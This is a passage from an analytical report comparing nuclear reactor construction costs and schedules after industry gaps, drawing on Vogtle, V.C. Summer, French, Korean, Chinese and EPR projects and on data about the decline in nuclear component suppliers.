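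The old test results apply to a copy only if it is exact, which can be hard to judge, as the purer Fogbank shows. A redesign has to be tested from the beginning, but its designers can use modern methods and leave out steps that nobody remembers how to perform.

A longer halt tends to favor redesign over exact recovery, because veterans retire while tools improve in industries that never stopped. In 2000 the computer models at Los Alamos were too crude to show whether another material would behave like Fogbank. By 2007 they were good enough for NNSA to spend $23 million developing an alternative, about the same as it spent fixing Fogbank. NNSA planned to certify the alternative as a backup but kept using Fogbank so that all its W76 warheads would be alike.

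According to GAO's 2020 report, refurbished warheads often differ from their original designs because a technology no longer exists or because environmental or health hazards rule out the old process.

Redesign can fail too. When NNSA refurbished the B61 bomb in the 2000s, it found that it could not reuse an old plastic part because the material did not work under certain conditions specified in a 1960s requirement. NNSA no longer made the plastic, so it spent an extra $11 million trying to develop a better one, but could not produce a version that held its shape. It then used the original plastic, taken from other B61s that it was dismantling. This was acceptable because the military no longer needed the bomb to work under those conditions. The military formally changed the requirement in March 2006, three months before production of the refurbished bombs began.

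## What drove the overruns at Vogtle and V.C. Summer

In 2013 American companies began building four AP1000 reactors, two at Vogtle in Georgia and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina. They finished only the Vogtle pair, about seven years late. Unlike the teams that remade Fogbank, they had no old process to recover. Their problems could have come from the long gap in reactor construction, the new design or the way they managed the projects.

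### Budgets, dates and outcomes

Spangler, Qin and colleagues (2025) collected most of the figures below in *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience*, a study led by Idaho National Laboratory. Costs are project totals and aren't adjusted for inflation, since V.C. Summer's estimates don't state a dollar year.

| | Vogtle 3 and 4 | V.C. Summer 2 and 3 |
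|---|---|---|
| First nuclear concrete | March and November 2013 | March and November 2013 |
| First budget | $14 billion | $9.8 billion |
| Planned start of operation | 2016–2017 | 2017–2018 |
| Last cost figure | About $35 billion | $24 billion (2017 forecast) |
| Outcome | Opened July 2023 and April 2024 | Abandoned in 2017 after more than $9 billion |

The two projects went over budget by similar proportions. Vogtle cost 2.5 times its first budget, or about 2.3 times after adjusting for inflation, and the last forecast for V.C. Summer was 2.4 times the original.

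Don Grace, who monitored Vogtle for Georgia's utility regulator from 2017 to 2024, wrote in Power Magazine's *What Was Learned from Building New Nuclear Reactors?* that construction and financing cost more than $35 billion. Spangler and colleagues put the overnight cost, which excludes interest, at about $11,000 per kilowatt, or roughly $24 billion for the two reactors. Most of the other $11 billion was probably interest, which grew as the work ran late.

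Westinghouse was building both plants in a consortium with the contractor Chicago Bridge & Iron, whose nuclear business it later bought. The overruns helped push Westinghouse into bankruptcy on March 29, 2017. V.C. Summer's owners had a fixed-price contract that made Westinghouse absorb any overruns, but the bankruptcy voided it. The owners then faced about $15 billion in further spending and stopped work on July 31. Vogtle's owners received $3.7 billion from Toshiba, Westinghouse's parent company, in return for releasing it from the project. They continued with Bechtel as the new contractor and extra support from regulators and the federal government.

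### An unfinished design

The most detailed evidence comes from Bechtel's *V.C. Summer Nuclear Generating Station Units 2 & 3 Project Assessment Report* (2016), which the owners commissioned through their lawyers. Bechtel spent about six weeks at the site in the fall of 2015. It was judging its competitors' work, but many of its figures came from those competitors' own records.

By then, two and a half years after the first concrete, Westinghouse said it had finished 94% of its share of the design and CB&I 82.5% of its. Bechtel expected the rest to take another 15 to 18 months. Engineers had put holds on more than 1,000 drawings, so crews could not yet use them. Crews often could not build what the released drawings showed, partly because the reinforcing steel was so complex and the tolerances so tight. Requests for changes were coming in faster than the engineers could settle them.

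A change could also require NRC permission. The projects used a licensing process that approves construction and operation together, on the assumption that the design is complete. Vogtle eventually needed more than 180 license amendments, and Spangler and colleagues found that the requests continued through almost all of construction.

Rod Adams, a nuclear advocate and former Navy engineer officer, blamed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Root cause of Vogtle and VC Summer delays* (2014), a column that the American Nuclear Society republished. In 2009 the NRC began requiring new designs to account for an aircraft crash. By then the owners had signed construction contracts and suppliers were making parts, but engineers had to redesign the shield building around the reactor. The foundations depended on that redesign, which the NRC approved in December 2011.

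The rule can explain a delay of about two and a half years and may explain why some drawings were still missing in 2013, but it explains the rest poorly. In 2014, Adams thought that Vogtle was progressing as fast as predicted and that the workforce was coping, yet the project took another decade.

### Late modules and misplaced materials

The AP1000 was supposed to be quick to build because factories would make it in hundreds of modules, including one weighing more than 2.3 million pounds, and cranes would lower them into place. Modular construction saves time only if the modules fit and arrive in the right order, since one late delivery can hold up everything that goes in after it.

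A factory in Louisiana was meant to supply modules to many AP1000 sites. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Vogtle Unit 3 Has Started Commercial Operations. What's Next for the AP1000?* reports that the factory lacked experience with nuclear standards and struggled to meet them. NRC inspectors found its quality assurance program inadequate. Modules arrived late or incomplete, and shipments waited for missing paperwork, according to the US Energy Department's account of Vogtle, as summarized in Reuters Events' *Vogtle's troubles bring US nuclear challenge into focus*. Engineers sometimes changed a design after production had begun, so the suppliers were not always at fault.

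Bechtel described the nuclear supply chain as "in a period of restart and growing pains", with companies still learning the rules and documentation. Its description is some of the best direct evidence that the long gap did harm. At V.C. Summer, about 40% of CB&I's 2,907 remaining deliveries were in the worst category for meeting the schedule, although Bechtel warned that CB&I's tracking was out of date.

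Some materials arrived long before anyone could use them and filled the warehouses and yards, where paper labels rotted or fell off. CB&I's inventory records were only 48% accurate, and staff sometimes reordered materials because they couldn't tell whether the site already had them. This had little to do with nuclear skill, since any large builder needs to keep track of its materials.

### Scheduling and oversight

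Bechtel found that the consortium's plans for V.C. Summer did not reflect what was happening on site. The schedule also contained fixed dates. Bechtel wanted the consortium to remove them so that a delay in one task would push back the tasks that depended on it.

V.C. Summer's owners were poorly equipped to challenge the contractors. South Carolina Electric & Gas, the lead owner, had 17 people in its engineering group, while Westinghouse and CB&I had about 790 assigned to the design. Bechtel advised the owners to add staff with experience of large construction projects. The owners had Bechtel's draft report by November 2015, more than a year and a half before they abandoned the project. The public saw it only in September 2017, when South Carolina's governor released it over the objections of a co-owner's lawyers (World Nuclear News, *US governor releases report on VC Summer flaws*).

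Opinions of Vogtle's management are more favorable, but some come from people its main owner hired. *Direct Testimony of Joseph A. Miller Jr. and Michael Skaggs* supported Georgia Power's request to recover $8.8 billion from customers. Miller and Skaggs judged the company's controls to be at least as good as one would expect on such a project. They also said that after the bankruptcy the managers deliberately set an aggressive schedule, because each month saved was worth about $90–100 million, or more than $1 billion a year. The testimony treats that choice as reasonable, but an unrealistic target can itself cause delay if it sends crews into areas that are not ready for them.

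### Rework, inexperienced crews and turnover

Rework was a major source of delay at Vogtle. The Energy Department reported that 40–80% of components failed their tests, depending on the period, and crews had to fix them. Some failures, including breaches of electrical standards and a problem with inspection reports that came to light in 2021, were serious enough that Georgia Power did not ask customers to pay for correcting them. In October 2015, engineers and field staff at V.C. Summer had 511 open reports of parts or work that did not meet requirements.

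Crews also took longer than planned. Forsyth and colleagues report that in 2020–21 Vogtle used about 1.3 to 1.4 hours of labor for each hour of planned work completed. Part of the reason was a severe shortage of workers in important trades, which forced contractors to hire inexperienced people. But an overoptimistic plan would produce the same ratio even if crews worked at a normal pace.

Turnover kept crews from getting better with practice. Half the electricians at Vogtle left, according to the Energy Department, and they took much of what they had learned on the job with them. David and Brachet found a similar pattern among paramedics. The long gap may explain why Vogtle had to hire beginners, but not why so many people quit. At V.C. Summer, morale was low in 2015, and Bechtel linked heavy turnover among office and supervisory staff to the commercial disputes there.

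COVID-19 made absenteeism much worse at Vogtle, which had as many as 2,800 positive cases in December 2021. The pandemic can explain only the later delays. When it began, both Vogtle reactors were already at least two years behind their original dates, and V.C. Summer's owners had long since abandoned their project.

### Contract disputes and who pays for an overrun

The companies began fighting over money before they had poured any nuclear concrete. Westinghouse and its partner billed Vogtle's owners an extra $58 million for excavation, claiming the owners had given them wrong information about the site. The owners paid half and the contractors sued for the rest. A separate dispute over delays in regulatory approval involved $800 million. At V.C. Summer, Bechtel thought such disputes were the main reason engineers were slow to answer requests from the people buying parts and building the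 plant.

Forsyth and colleagues offer an explanation for why nuclear projects produce so many lawsuits. If the reactor designer makes an error in a drawing, the parts supplier has to stop, the construction crew waits for the parts, and the bank earns more interest. The owner pays all of them, although only the designer made a mistake. The researchers' model of a well-run and a typical 1987 plant shows how large these mismatches can get, because it tracks both who caused the extra $1.31 billion and who received it.

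| Party | Share of overrun caused | Share received as payment |
|---|---|---|
| Design and management team | 41% | 38% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26% | 31% |
| Regulator | 22% | 0% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11% | 13% |
| Creditors | 0% | 18% |

Under a fixed-price contract, the subcontractors in this example would lose $61 million and the suppliers $22 million because of other parties' mistakes, so both would have reason to sue. A cost-plus contract would remove that reason, but it would also remove most of their incentive to control costs. The researchers conclude that owners need their own strong team under either contract, much as Bechtel advised at V.C. Summer.

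The model represents rework with a factor R, which is the product of separate factors for the designer's skill (1.127), the subcontractors' skill (1.063) and unfinished design (1.107). Together they raise the cost of materials by about 33%. Labor productivity, p, is 75% of the well-run plant's level, a figure based on the hours at Vogtle. Labor costs therefore rise by a factor of R / p, or about 1.77. Construction time rises by a factor of:

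0.3 × (R / p) + 0.7

This comes to 1.23, enough to explain about 17 of the 26 extra months the typical plant took. The researchers attribute the other nine to late supplies only because those months are left over. Suppliers therefore account for 40% of the delay in the model, but that share could be too high if other things also held up construction.

In the model, rework accounts for 48% of the cost overrun, low productivity for 30%, interest for 18% and the direct effect of late supplies for 4%. These percentages should not be applied to Vogtle, because builders of the 1987 plants faced different rules and were not returning from a long gap. But the model suggests that inexperienced crews would explain only part of the overrun. Even if inexperience caused all of the low productivity, it would also have to cause much of the rework to account for most of the overrun.

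### Which causes follow from the gap

Spangler and colleagues divide Vogtle's problems into those of a first-of-a-kind plant and those of the "first in a long time", which include the loss of experienced workers and suppliers. They put the unfinished design in the first group, but this is debatable, because every new design is unfinished at some point and the companies could have waited to start building. The table therefore lists the decision to start early under management.

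| Cause | Most likely source | Why the sorting is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished design | Management | The aircraft rule forced a late redesign |
| License amendments | New design | A finished design would have needed fewer |
| Late or defective modules | Gap and new design | Engineers changed drawings during production |
| Poor scheduling and oversight | Management | Owners had little recent practice |
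| Failed tests and rework | All three | Records rarely separate bad work from bad drawings |
| Inexperienced crews | Gap | Other construction also competes for skilled workers |
| High turnover | Management | Workers may also have doubted the trade's future |
| Contract disputes | Management | A new design makes a fixed price riskier |
| COVID-19 | None of these | A faster project would have missed it |

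China's first AP1000s also took about twice as long to build as planned, although China had not stopped building reactors. The new design could therefore have caused serious delays at Vogtle and V.C. Summer even if the US had not paused construction.

Management is the hardest cause to classify, because some of its mistakes may have come from lack of practice. But the United States still had some experienced nuclear managers. The small team that Bechtel sent to V.C. Summer had more than 300 years of combined experience in designing and building nuclear plants. The owners could have hired people like them from the beginning, so their own lack of experienced staff was partly a choice.

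The gap more convincingly explains the shortage of trained crews and qualified suppliers, since owners and contractors could not quickly hire thousands of people with recent nuclear experience. Grace's article adds that planners of the nuclear revival had intended to build 14 AP1000s, but gas became cheaper and forecasts of electricity demand fell, and only the two at Vogtle were completed. The module factory then lost its expected customers. With 14 reactors, the industry could have spread the expense of training workers and suppliers much more widely, so weak demand raised Vogtle's cost even where the builders did learn.

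### How much cheaper was Vogtle 4?

The Energy Department estimates that Unit 4 cost about 20% less than Unit 3, according to Spangler and colleagues. In 2024, one of the department's advisers mentioned a larger saving of 30%. The department also says that crews reached important testing milestones 38–76% faster on Unit 4 and that requests for engineering help fell by about half. One large test, which runs the plant's systems hot before crews load fuel, took 94 days on Unit 3 and 42 on Unit 4.

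The construction dates show no such improvement. Unit 3 took 124 months from first concrete to commercial operation, and Unit 4 took 125. Spangler and colleagues found no consistent reduction in the time between milestones from Unit 3 to Unit 4. The dates are a poor measure of learning, though, because the two units shared workers. When crews stayed on Unit 3 to correct mistakes, work on Unit 4 was delayed, even if they later did the same job there in half the time.

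Part of the cost saving probably came, as with any second unit, from engineering that the companies had already paid for on the first, such as corrected drawings and license amendments. The faster tests are better evidence that people had become more skilled, although corrected equipment and procedures would also speed up testing. To separate the two effects, researchers would need the hours spent on each task at both units, which Spangler and colleagues say are not public.

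The saving from Vogtle's finished design will last longer than the saving from its electricians' skill, because a company could still use the design ten years from now, when the electricians' skill will have faded or they will have moved to other work.

### What the next AP1000s might cost

Spangler and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the United States built more two-reactor AP1000 plants. In their moderate scenario, they account for the industry's relative inactivity since Vogtle.

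| Plant | Overnight cost per kilowatt | Construction time |
|---|---|---|
| Second | $10,000 | 7 years |
| Third | $7,800 | 6 years |
| Fourth | $6,200 | 5.5 years |

The second plant would therefore cost only about a tenth less than Vogtle's $11,000 per kilowatt, though that figure mixes dollars from different years. The cost would then fall by 38% between the second plant and the fourth, as the total number of plants doubles. At the planners' usual 6% learning rate, it would fall only to $9,400. Besides practice, the researchers expect factors such as standard designs and better management to help, and they base their optimism partly on faster construction in China. But they call the projections academic and warn investors not to rely on them. They also say the savings require steady building without a large gap between projects.

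NucNet's *Economics of Nuclear* reports that in July 2025 Westinghouse announced plans for ten AP1000s in the United States, with construction to begin by 2030. *Whither Nuclear?* (Huntoon, 2025) notes that Westinghouse, its owners and the US government later announced $80 billion of investment in new nuclear plants. Before interest, that would cover almost exactly ten AP1000s if costs followed the moderate scenario and then stayed at $6,200, or about seven if they stayed at $10,000.

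These plans do not commit a buyer to a particular reactor. Even a license is weak evidence of an order, since the Center on Global Energy Policy counts three other utilities that spent millions of dollars on AP1000 licenses and never went ahead. A signed and financed construction contract would be stronger evidence, although V.C. Summer's owners had a contract and still abandoned the project. People have also discussed finishing the reactors there.

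Vogtle's workers have less reason than its designers to wait for another reactor project. About a year after Unit 4 opened, Spangler and colleagues already listed the lack of a skilled workforce as a barrier to rapid expansion. If the next project starts in 2030, about six years will have passed since the last one ended. In the small model of a stall, with experience fading by 20% a year, only about a quarter of it would remain. The real figure depends on how many of Vogtle's electricians, welders and supervisors have found similar work and would come back for another reactor.

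## Continuous and interrupted reactor programs compared

Vogtle combined a long gap with a new design, so other countries' reactors are a better test of whether gaps raise costs. France, South Korea, Japan and China each built reactors steadily for decades, and if gaps make reactors expensive, costs there should have stayed level or fallen. China also built the AP1000 while its industry was busy with other reactors, which comes closer than any other case to separating the effect of a new design from the effect of a gap.

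### Rising costs in France

France came about as close as any Western country has to building standardized reactors without interruption. In the 1970s it ordered reactors in large batches, at times five or six a year, and the national utility, EDF, managed all their construction. By 1976 France had settled on one type, the pressurized water reactor, which it built under license from Westinghouse. Engineers changed the design only when a new batch began. France ended up with 58 of these reactors, and about three-quarters of their capacity came online in the 1980s.

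Reactor costs in France still rose. Grubler (2009), in *An assessment of the costs of the French nuclear PWR program 1970–2000*, estimated that the last reactors cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the first, after inflation. He published the result a year later in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010). He had no bills for individual plants, so he divided each year's total construction spending among the reactors then under way, assuming that spending on each one rises to a peak and then falls. Across 24 combinations of data and assumptions, the increase ranged from threefold to just over fourfold.

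In 2012 the French audit office, the Cour des Comptes, published the actual cost of each pair of reactors. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, compared these figures with Grubler's and found that his estimates were about right for the early reactors but too high for the later ones. The last pair, at Civaux, cost only 1.5 times as much per kilowatt as the first, at Fessenheim. That comparison slightly understates the rise in costs, because the pair before Civaux, at Chooz, cost nearly twice as much as Fessenheim.

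The audit figures are also incomplete. They include €73 billion of construction costs but omit another €10 billion for engineering, labor and preparing the plants to operate (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016, *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*). Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel obtained the missing engineering costs from EDF for *Nuclear reactors’ construction costs* (2013). In their figures, Chooz cost about 2.4 times as much per kilowatt as a pair of reactors at Tricastin that EDF finished about 20 years earlier.

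French costs therefore probably rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5, depending on the reactors compared. American costs rose far more. But at the 6% learning rate that planners use, French plants should have become about a quarter cheaper between the first pair and the 58th reactor.

### What changed while France kept building

Grubler blamed the increase mainly on France's gradual move away from standardization. EDF moved from 900-megawatt reactors to 1,300-megawatt ones, hoping for economies of scale. French engineers then replaced parts of the Westinghouse design with their own, and the program ended with the N4, an entirely French design of which EDF built only four. The average construction time grew from 63 months for the first series to 126 for the N4.

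He also thought that keeping its industry alive had cost France money. Planners in 1973 expected the country to use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used only 430, so EDF had ordered far too many reactors. After 1981, builders stretched out some of the remaining work to hold on to skilled people and factories. Avoiding a lapse in this way also cost money, because a slower project ties up workers and equipment for longer.

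Each change of design seems to have set the builders back, judging by the audit figures that Escobar Rangel and Lévêque reproduce. For each of the three larger designs, the first pair of reactors cost the most and the next pair cost 20–24% less, but costs didn't keep falling after that. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's own estimate of learning is smaller. Each completed reactor of the same type was associated with about 0.6% lower costs, while experience with reactors in general was associated with higher costs. They had only 29 pairs, and reactor size, construction time and total experience all increased together, so an ordinary regression could not separate their effects. The learning effect appeared only when they used a statistical method that first combines related variables.

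Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel had better data for this question because they combined French and American reactors into 128 observations. Cost and construction time affect each other, since a long project costs more, but a utility may also pay extra to finish sooner. The researchers therefore used expected growth in electricity demand as an outside influence on construction time, because a utility that expects demand to grow is in a greater hurry to finish.

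They found that experience lowered costs only when the same architect-engineer had already built the same model. Experience with other models brought no significant saving and lengthened construction. They estimated that a firm's second unit of a model costs 12.4% less than its first. This may be too high, because they multiplied the effect of a 1% increase in experience by 100 to represent a doubling. Compounding the effect instead gives a saving of about 8%, close to the planners' 6%.

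A firm can apparently lose the benefit of its experience by switching designs, even if it never stops work. Benkard found something similar at Lockheed, where building one version of the TriStar gave only part of the experience needed for the other. Neither of the French studies accounts for experience fading over time, so they can't show how much a pause would have added to the loss.

The two studies also disagree about reactor size. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that larger reactors cost more per kilowatt, while Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that a reactor 10% larger cost about 5% less per kilowatt, despite taking longer to build. If the later study is right, the new designs, rather than the larger size, raised costs in France.

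### Falling costs in South Korea, and a dispute about the data

South Korea is the best-known example of reactors getting cheaper. In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors built worldwide. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary from the Breakthrough Institute, the research group where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, reports that Korean costs fell continuously. *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, by Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, quotes a passage from the 2016 paper stating that Korean costs had halved by the time of the most recent reactors.

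Korea first imported large foreign reactors and only later developed its own design. One utility designs, builds, owns and operates all the plants. Korea therefore had steady orders and a single builder, which make it easy for the same people to repeat the same design.

In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus named Japan and India as other countries that kept building and had stable or falling costs. Koomey and colleagues concluded from the same data that India's costs had risen, and that Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs seemed to have fallen in the modern era. On that reading, Japan's costs stayed level at best.

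The Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility, and Koomey and colleagues noted that nobody had audited them independently. Gilbert and colleagues noticed that the number of Korean reactors varied between 24 and 28 within the paper, and suspected that the utility had supplied estimates for some unfinished reactors. They also pointed out that recent Korean reactors, at about $2,000 per kilowatt, were no cheaper than many that other countries had started in the 1970s. Korea's costs may have started high and fallen to an ordinary level.

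Both groups of critics objected that overnight costs leave out interest, which Gilbert and colleagues say can make up 12% to 54% of the upfront cost. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied in *Apples and oranges* that interest depends so much on each country's economy and financing that including it would hide any trend in construction costs. They also accused their critics of confusing a rise in costs from one reactor to the next with a cost overrun on a single project.

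Overnight cost, which excludes financing costs, is the better measure of a gap's effect because a halt in construction does not set national interest rates. But it can hide slow work, so construction times matter too. They are also easier to verify than costs, and since 1990 Japan, South Korea and China have all built faster than the global median. The Breakthrough Institute has put its cost data online, so others can check its calculations, but they can't check the Korean utility's bills. The decline in Korean costs is plausible, but its exact size is uncertain.

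### China's repeated designs

*Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) compiles construction costs for Chinese plants from public sources and finds that they had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since. A Chinese reactor now usually takes five or six years to build, roughly half as long as a French or American one.

They attribute the drop mainly to domestic suppliers. From the 1990s to 2005, China imported reactors, but its own companies did the civil engineering and made the simpler parts. Between 2005 and 2010, its companies moved on to more complex and safety-critical parts, and China built about 30 reactors of two domestically developed models. Some Chinese parts, including tubes, ring cranes and charging pumps, cost half as much as imported ones. Plants with a larger share of domestic content also cost less per kilowatt.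 This doesn't prove that local suppliers caused the saving, because Chinese builders were also gaining experience as domestic content grew.

Steady demand and stable rules supported those suppliers. The government offered state-owned nuclear companies low-interest loans and stable electricity prices, and a central authority coordinated standardization, so a factory could keep making the same part. Liu and colleagues say larger plants and accumulated experience cannot fully explain the savings.

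Costs have stayed level since then, although continuous building would be expected to keep lowering them. China's fleet has at least doubled twice since the early 2000s, which should have cut costs by about 12% at a learning rate of 6% per doubling. But China adopted more advanced safety features after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and these may have offset that saving. China could also make the saving from replacing imports only once. Continuity may have helped mostly by keeping domestic suppliers in business and preventing costs from rising as they did elsewhere.

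### Europe's EPRs after long gaps

The European Pressurized Reactor (EPR) is a large reactor designed by France's Framatome and Germany's Siemens. Finland began building the first one, Olkiluoto 3, in 2005, about 30 years after its previous reactor. The fixed-price contract was for €3 billion, and Escobar Rangel and Lévêque report that the cost had reached €5.7 billion by 2010. Outside estimates of the final cost run to about €11 billion, and the supplier bore much of it. The reactor was due in 2009 but began regular operation in 2023.

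France started building Flamanville 3 in 2007, about 16 years after its last construction start. *French Lessons* (2025), by the American think tank ITIF, reports that EDF planned to build it in 54 months for €3.2 billion. The reactor took 17 years and cost more than €23 billion, and in November 2025 it was still not running at full power. The later figure probably includes interest and inflation, so the sevenfold increase overstates the overrun in construction costs. But by the end of 2012, EDF's estimate had reached €8.5 billion, according to Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel.

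Britain poured the first concrete for a reactor at Hinkley Point C in 2018, 30 years after starting its previous one. EDF had budgeted £18 billion, in 2015 prices, for the two reactors there and planned to open the first in 2025. In January 2024 it raised the estimate to £31–35 billion and said the first reactor would open between 2029 and 2031. The plant was still under construction in late 2026.

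These projects fit the view that a gap is expensive, but all three used a design that was new to the country. The gap alone is a particularly weak explanation for Flamanville, because France had the shortest gap of the three and was still operating a large fleet of reactors. If longer gaps do more damage, France should have done better than Finland, yet their projects took about the same time. ITIF blames poor choices and worse management.

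### The first AP1000s, built by an active industry

China agreed in 2007 to build four AP1000s, two at Sanmen and two at Haiyang. Work on Sanmen 1 began in April 2009, within a year of other construction starts in China, so crews and suppliers had recent practice. China had planned to open Sanmen 1 in 2013 and Haiyang 1 in 2014. Sanmen 1 entered commercial operation on September 21, 2018, according to NucNet, and Haiyang 1 followed that fall, as Power Magazine reported. Sanmen 1 was about five years late and Haiyang 1 about four.

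IEEE Spectrum's *A Bittersweet Milestone for the World’s Safest Nuclear Reactors* reports that design flaws and construction mistakes caused at least as much of the delay as safety checks after Fukushima. The large pumps that circulate water through the reactor had to be sent back for changes after delivery. Nuclear Engineering International reported in 2015 that the replacements for Sanmen had arrived only at the end of 2014, when the first reactor should already have been running. In 2015 inspectors also found that workers had installed a steam pipe incorrectly. Even an active workforce evidently makes mistakes when it builds something unfamiliar.

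China's first EPR, at Taishan, was also delayed. Ng, in *CGN Power's latest project delay deals another blow to China's nuclear energy*, reported its third postponement in two years. It opened in December 2018, about five years late.

| Reactors | Gap in domestic starts | Design | Years to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 900 MW series | None | Licensed from Westinghouse | 5.3–5.6 |
| France, last series | None | New (N4) | 10.5 |
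| China, typical | None | Mostly repeated | 5–6 |
| Sanmen 1, China | None | New (AP1000) | 9.4 |
| Haiyang 1, China | None | New (AP1000) | 9.1 |
| Taishan 1, China | None | New (EPR) | 9.1 |
| Vogtle 3, United States | About 35 years | New (AP1000) | 10.3 |
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | About 30 years | New (EPR) | 17.7 |
| Flamanville 3, France | About 16 years | New (EPR) | 17 |
| Hinkley Point C, Britain | About 30 years | New to Britain (EPR) | 8 so far |

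Even without a gap, new designs took nine to ten and a half years to build, compared with five or six for familiar ones. Vogtle 3 falls within the range for new designs. It took only 11 months (about 10%) longer than Sanmen 1, although the US industry had been idle for decades. American plants begun in 1974–75, when the industry was still busy, took 11 years on average.

Olkiluoto and Flamanville took almost twice as long as Taishan. One possible reason is that they were also the first EPRs anywhere, so their builders found problems that the Chinese could then avoid. With the AP1000 the order was reversed, because China started four years before Georgia did. A rough calculation can use this difference. Suppose that being the first to build a design multiplies construction time by F, and that building in the West after a gap, instead of in China, multiplies it by G. Flamanville against Taishan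 then gives one equation, and Vogtle against Sanmen gives the other:

F × G = 17 / 9.1 ≈ 1.87

G / F = 10.3 / 9.4 ≈ 1.10

Solving them gives a G of about 1.43 and an F of about 1.31. On these figures, a second AP1000 project in an industry that had never stopped would have taken about 7.2 years, about three years less than Vogtle 3 took. The same factors give 13 years for the first reactor at Hinkley Point C, which would mean the end of 2031, the late end of EDF's forecast.

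Four reactors are too few for a precise estimate, and G includes everything that makes building slower in the West than in China, such as different rules, managers and working hours. The contractors' bankruptcy and COVID-19 also slowed Vogtle. The gap therefore probably accounts for no more than about three of the ten years Vogtle 3 took to build, and perhaps only one if being first makes little difference.

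The Chinese AP1000s were not completely free of the American gap, however, because Westinghouse designed them and its home market had not started building a reactor in about three decades. If a lack of practice led its engineers to misjudge the pumps or leave the design unfinished, the gap also delayed the reactors in China. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of inexperienced crews and site managers well, but the effect of inexperienced designers much less well. The Chinese and American plants probably also differed in parts of their design, because construction at Sanmen began before engineers redesigned the AP1000's shield building to meet the American rule on aircraft crashes.

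The gap in US reactor construction could explain more of Vogtle's cost than of its schedule, because the AP1000 took about as long to build there as in China but cost far more per kilowatt. Lower Chinese wages must account for part of the cost difference, and Liu and colleagues warn that exchange rates and inflation make direct comparisons between countries unreliable. But inexperience could also raise costs without much delay if the workforce used far more labor to finish at almost the same time. Hours worked per reactor would be a fairer measure than price, since they do not depend on wages or currencies.

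### Whether continuity is enough, or necessary

Building reactors without a pause is not enough to keep costs down. France built continuously during its main program, but its reactors still became more expensive and took twice as long to build. China's builders were as experienced as any in the world in 2009, but the AP1000 still took them several years longer than planned. The programs that did better combined steady orders with repeated designs and a stable group of builders and suppliers.

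It is harder to say whether continuity is necessary. Every project here that followed a long gap was expensive, but each also used a design its builders had never completed. The comparison still lacks a familiar design built after a long gap. If such a project cost about as much as it did before the gap, that would show that an industry can overcome a gap with a good design and careful preparation.

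China's early reactor program suggests that a country can regain lost capability. In the 1990s China's industry had little experience and depended on imports, and its reactors cost about twice as much as they did a decade or so later. A country that had lost nearly all its know-how might recover at a similar pace, but it would have to order reactors steadily for a decade or so and pay more for the early ones.

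France has announced plans for up to 14 more reactors, which give it a chance to apply what it learned at Flamanville. ITIF reports that one lesson France drew from the project was to use fewer and simpler components, and EDF intends to build a simplified version of the EPR called the EPR2. The change may well be worth making, but if Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel are right that learning depends on repeating the same model, French crews will be able to use only part of their experience, and the first EPR2 will again have the costs of a new design.

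## What happens to nuclear suppliers when orders stop

Chinese reactors became cheaper partly because Chinese factories could count on steady work. American factories could no longer count on it after utilities stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s. Nuclear suppliers need special certificates, so the number of firms that kept them provides an unusually long record of how a supply base shrinks.

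### Earning and keeping an N-stamp

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) began certifying makers of nuclear components in 1968, according to its *Nuclear Component Certification*. A firm that wants an N-stamp writes a quality manual setting out who does each job, when and how, and trains its staff to follow it. According to Lockwood's *ASME Nuclear Certification Overview* (2024), a survey team then reads the manual and visits the shop to check that the firm follows it, using a sample item as a test. An ASME committee reviews the findings and votes on whether to issue a certificate, which lasts three years and covers a particular location and range of work.

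Much of the effort goes into records, because a firm must be able to show what a part is made of and that the people who welded and inspected it were qualified. Survey teams often find missing training records, incorrect documents from the firm's own suppliers, and manuals that don't match what the shop does.

Most of the cost of keeping a stamp stays the same however little the firm sells. *Survival of the Nuclear Industry in the United States and Abroad*, a 1984 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, put that cost at $25,000 to $150,000 a year in the early 1980s. Certification accounted for just $5,000 to $10,000 every three years. The rest went mainly on setting aside part of the plant and keeping one or two employees for the paperwork. One supplier charged about $300 for an ordinary valve and $4,000 for the same valve with a stamp. If the whole $3,700 difference went toward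 keeping the stamp, the firm would have to sell 7 to 41 stamped valves a year to break even. The true number would be higher, because each stamped valve also needs its own records.

If a firm lets its certificate lapse for lack of orders and its products then change, it needs both another survey and new qualification tests to return to the nuclear market. Those tests took one to five years for some new product lines.

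### Where the figure of 400 suppliers comes from

Accounts of the industry's decline often begin with a figure of about 400 suppliers and 900 certificates around 1980. These numbers probably come from ASME, which told the Office of Technology Assessment that about 400 companies, including Canadian ones, held about 900 N-stamps at the end of 1982. By 2007, according to Lockwood's data, American and Canadian firms held 210 certificates of the same types, a fall of 77%.

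His data also include a yearly series.

| Year | US component makers | US material suppliers | Firms in other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 391 | 106 | 86 |
| 1985 | 249 | 72 | 94 |
| 1990 | 123 | 45 | 72 |
| 2000 | 82 | 29 | 67 |
| 2005 | 78 | 23 | 66 |
| 2010 | 102 | 30 | 125 |

The numbers in this series are almost certainly counts of companies, although the spreadsheet behind it labels them as certificates. The series gives 114 for the United States in 2007, and a separate tally from that year lists 108 American companies holding 225 certificates.

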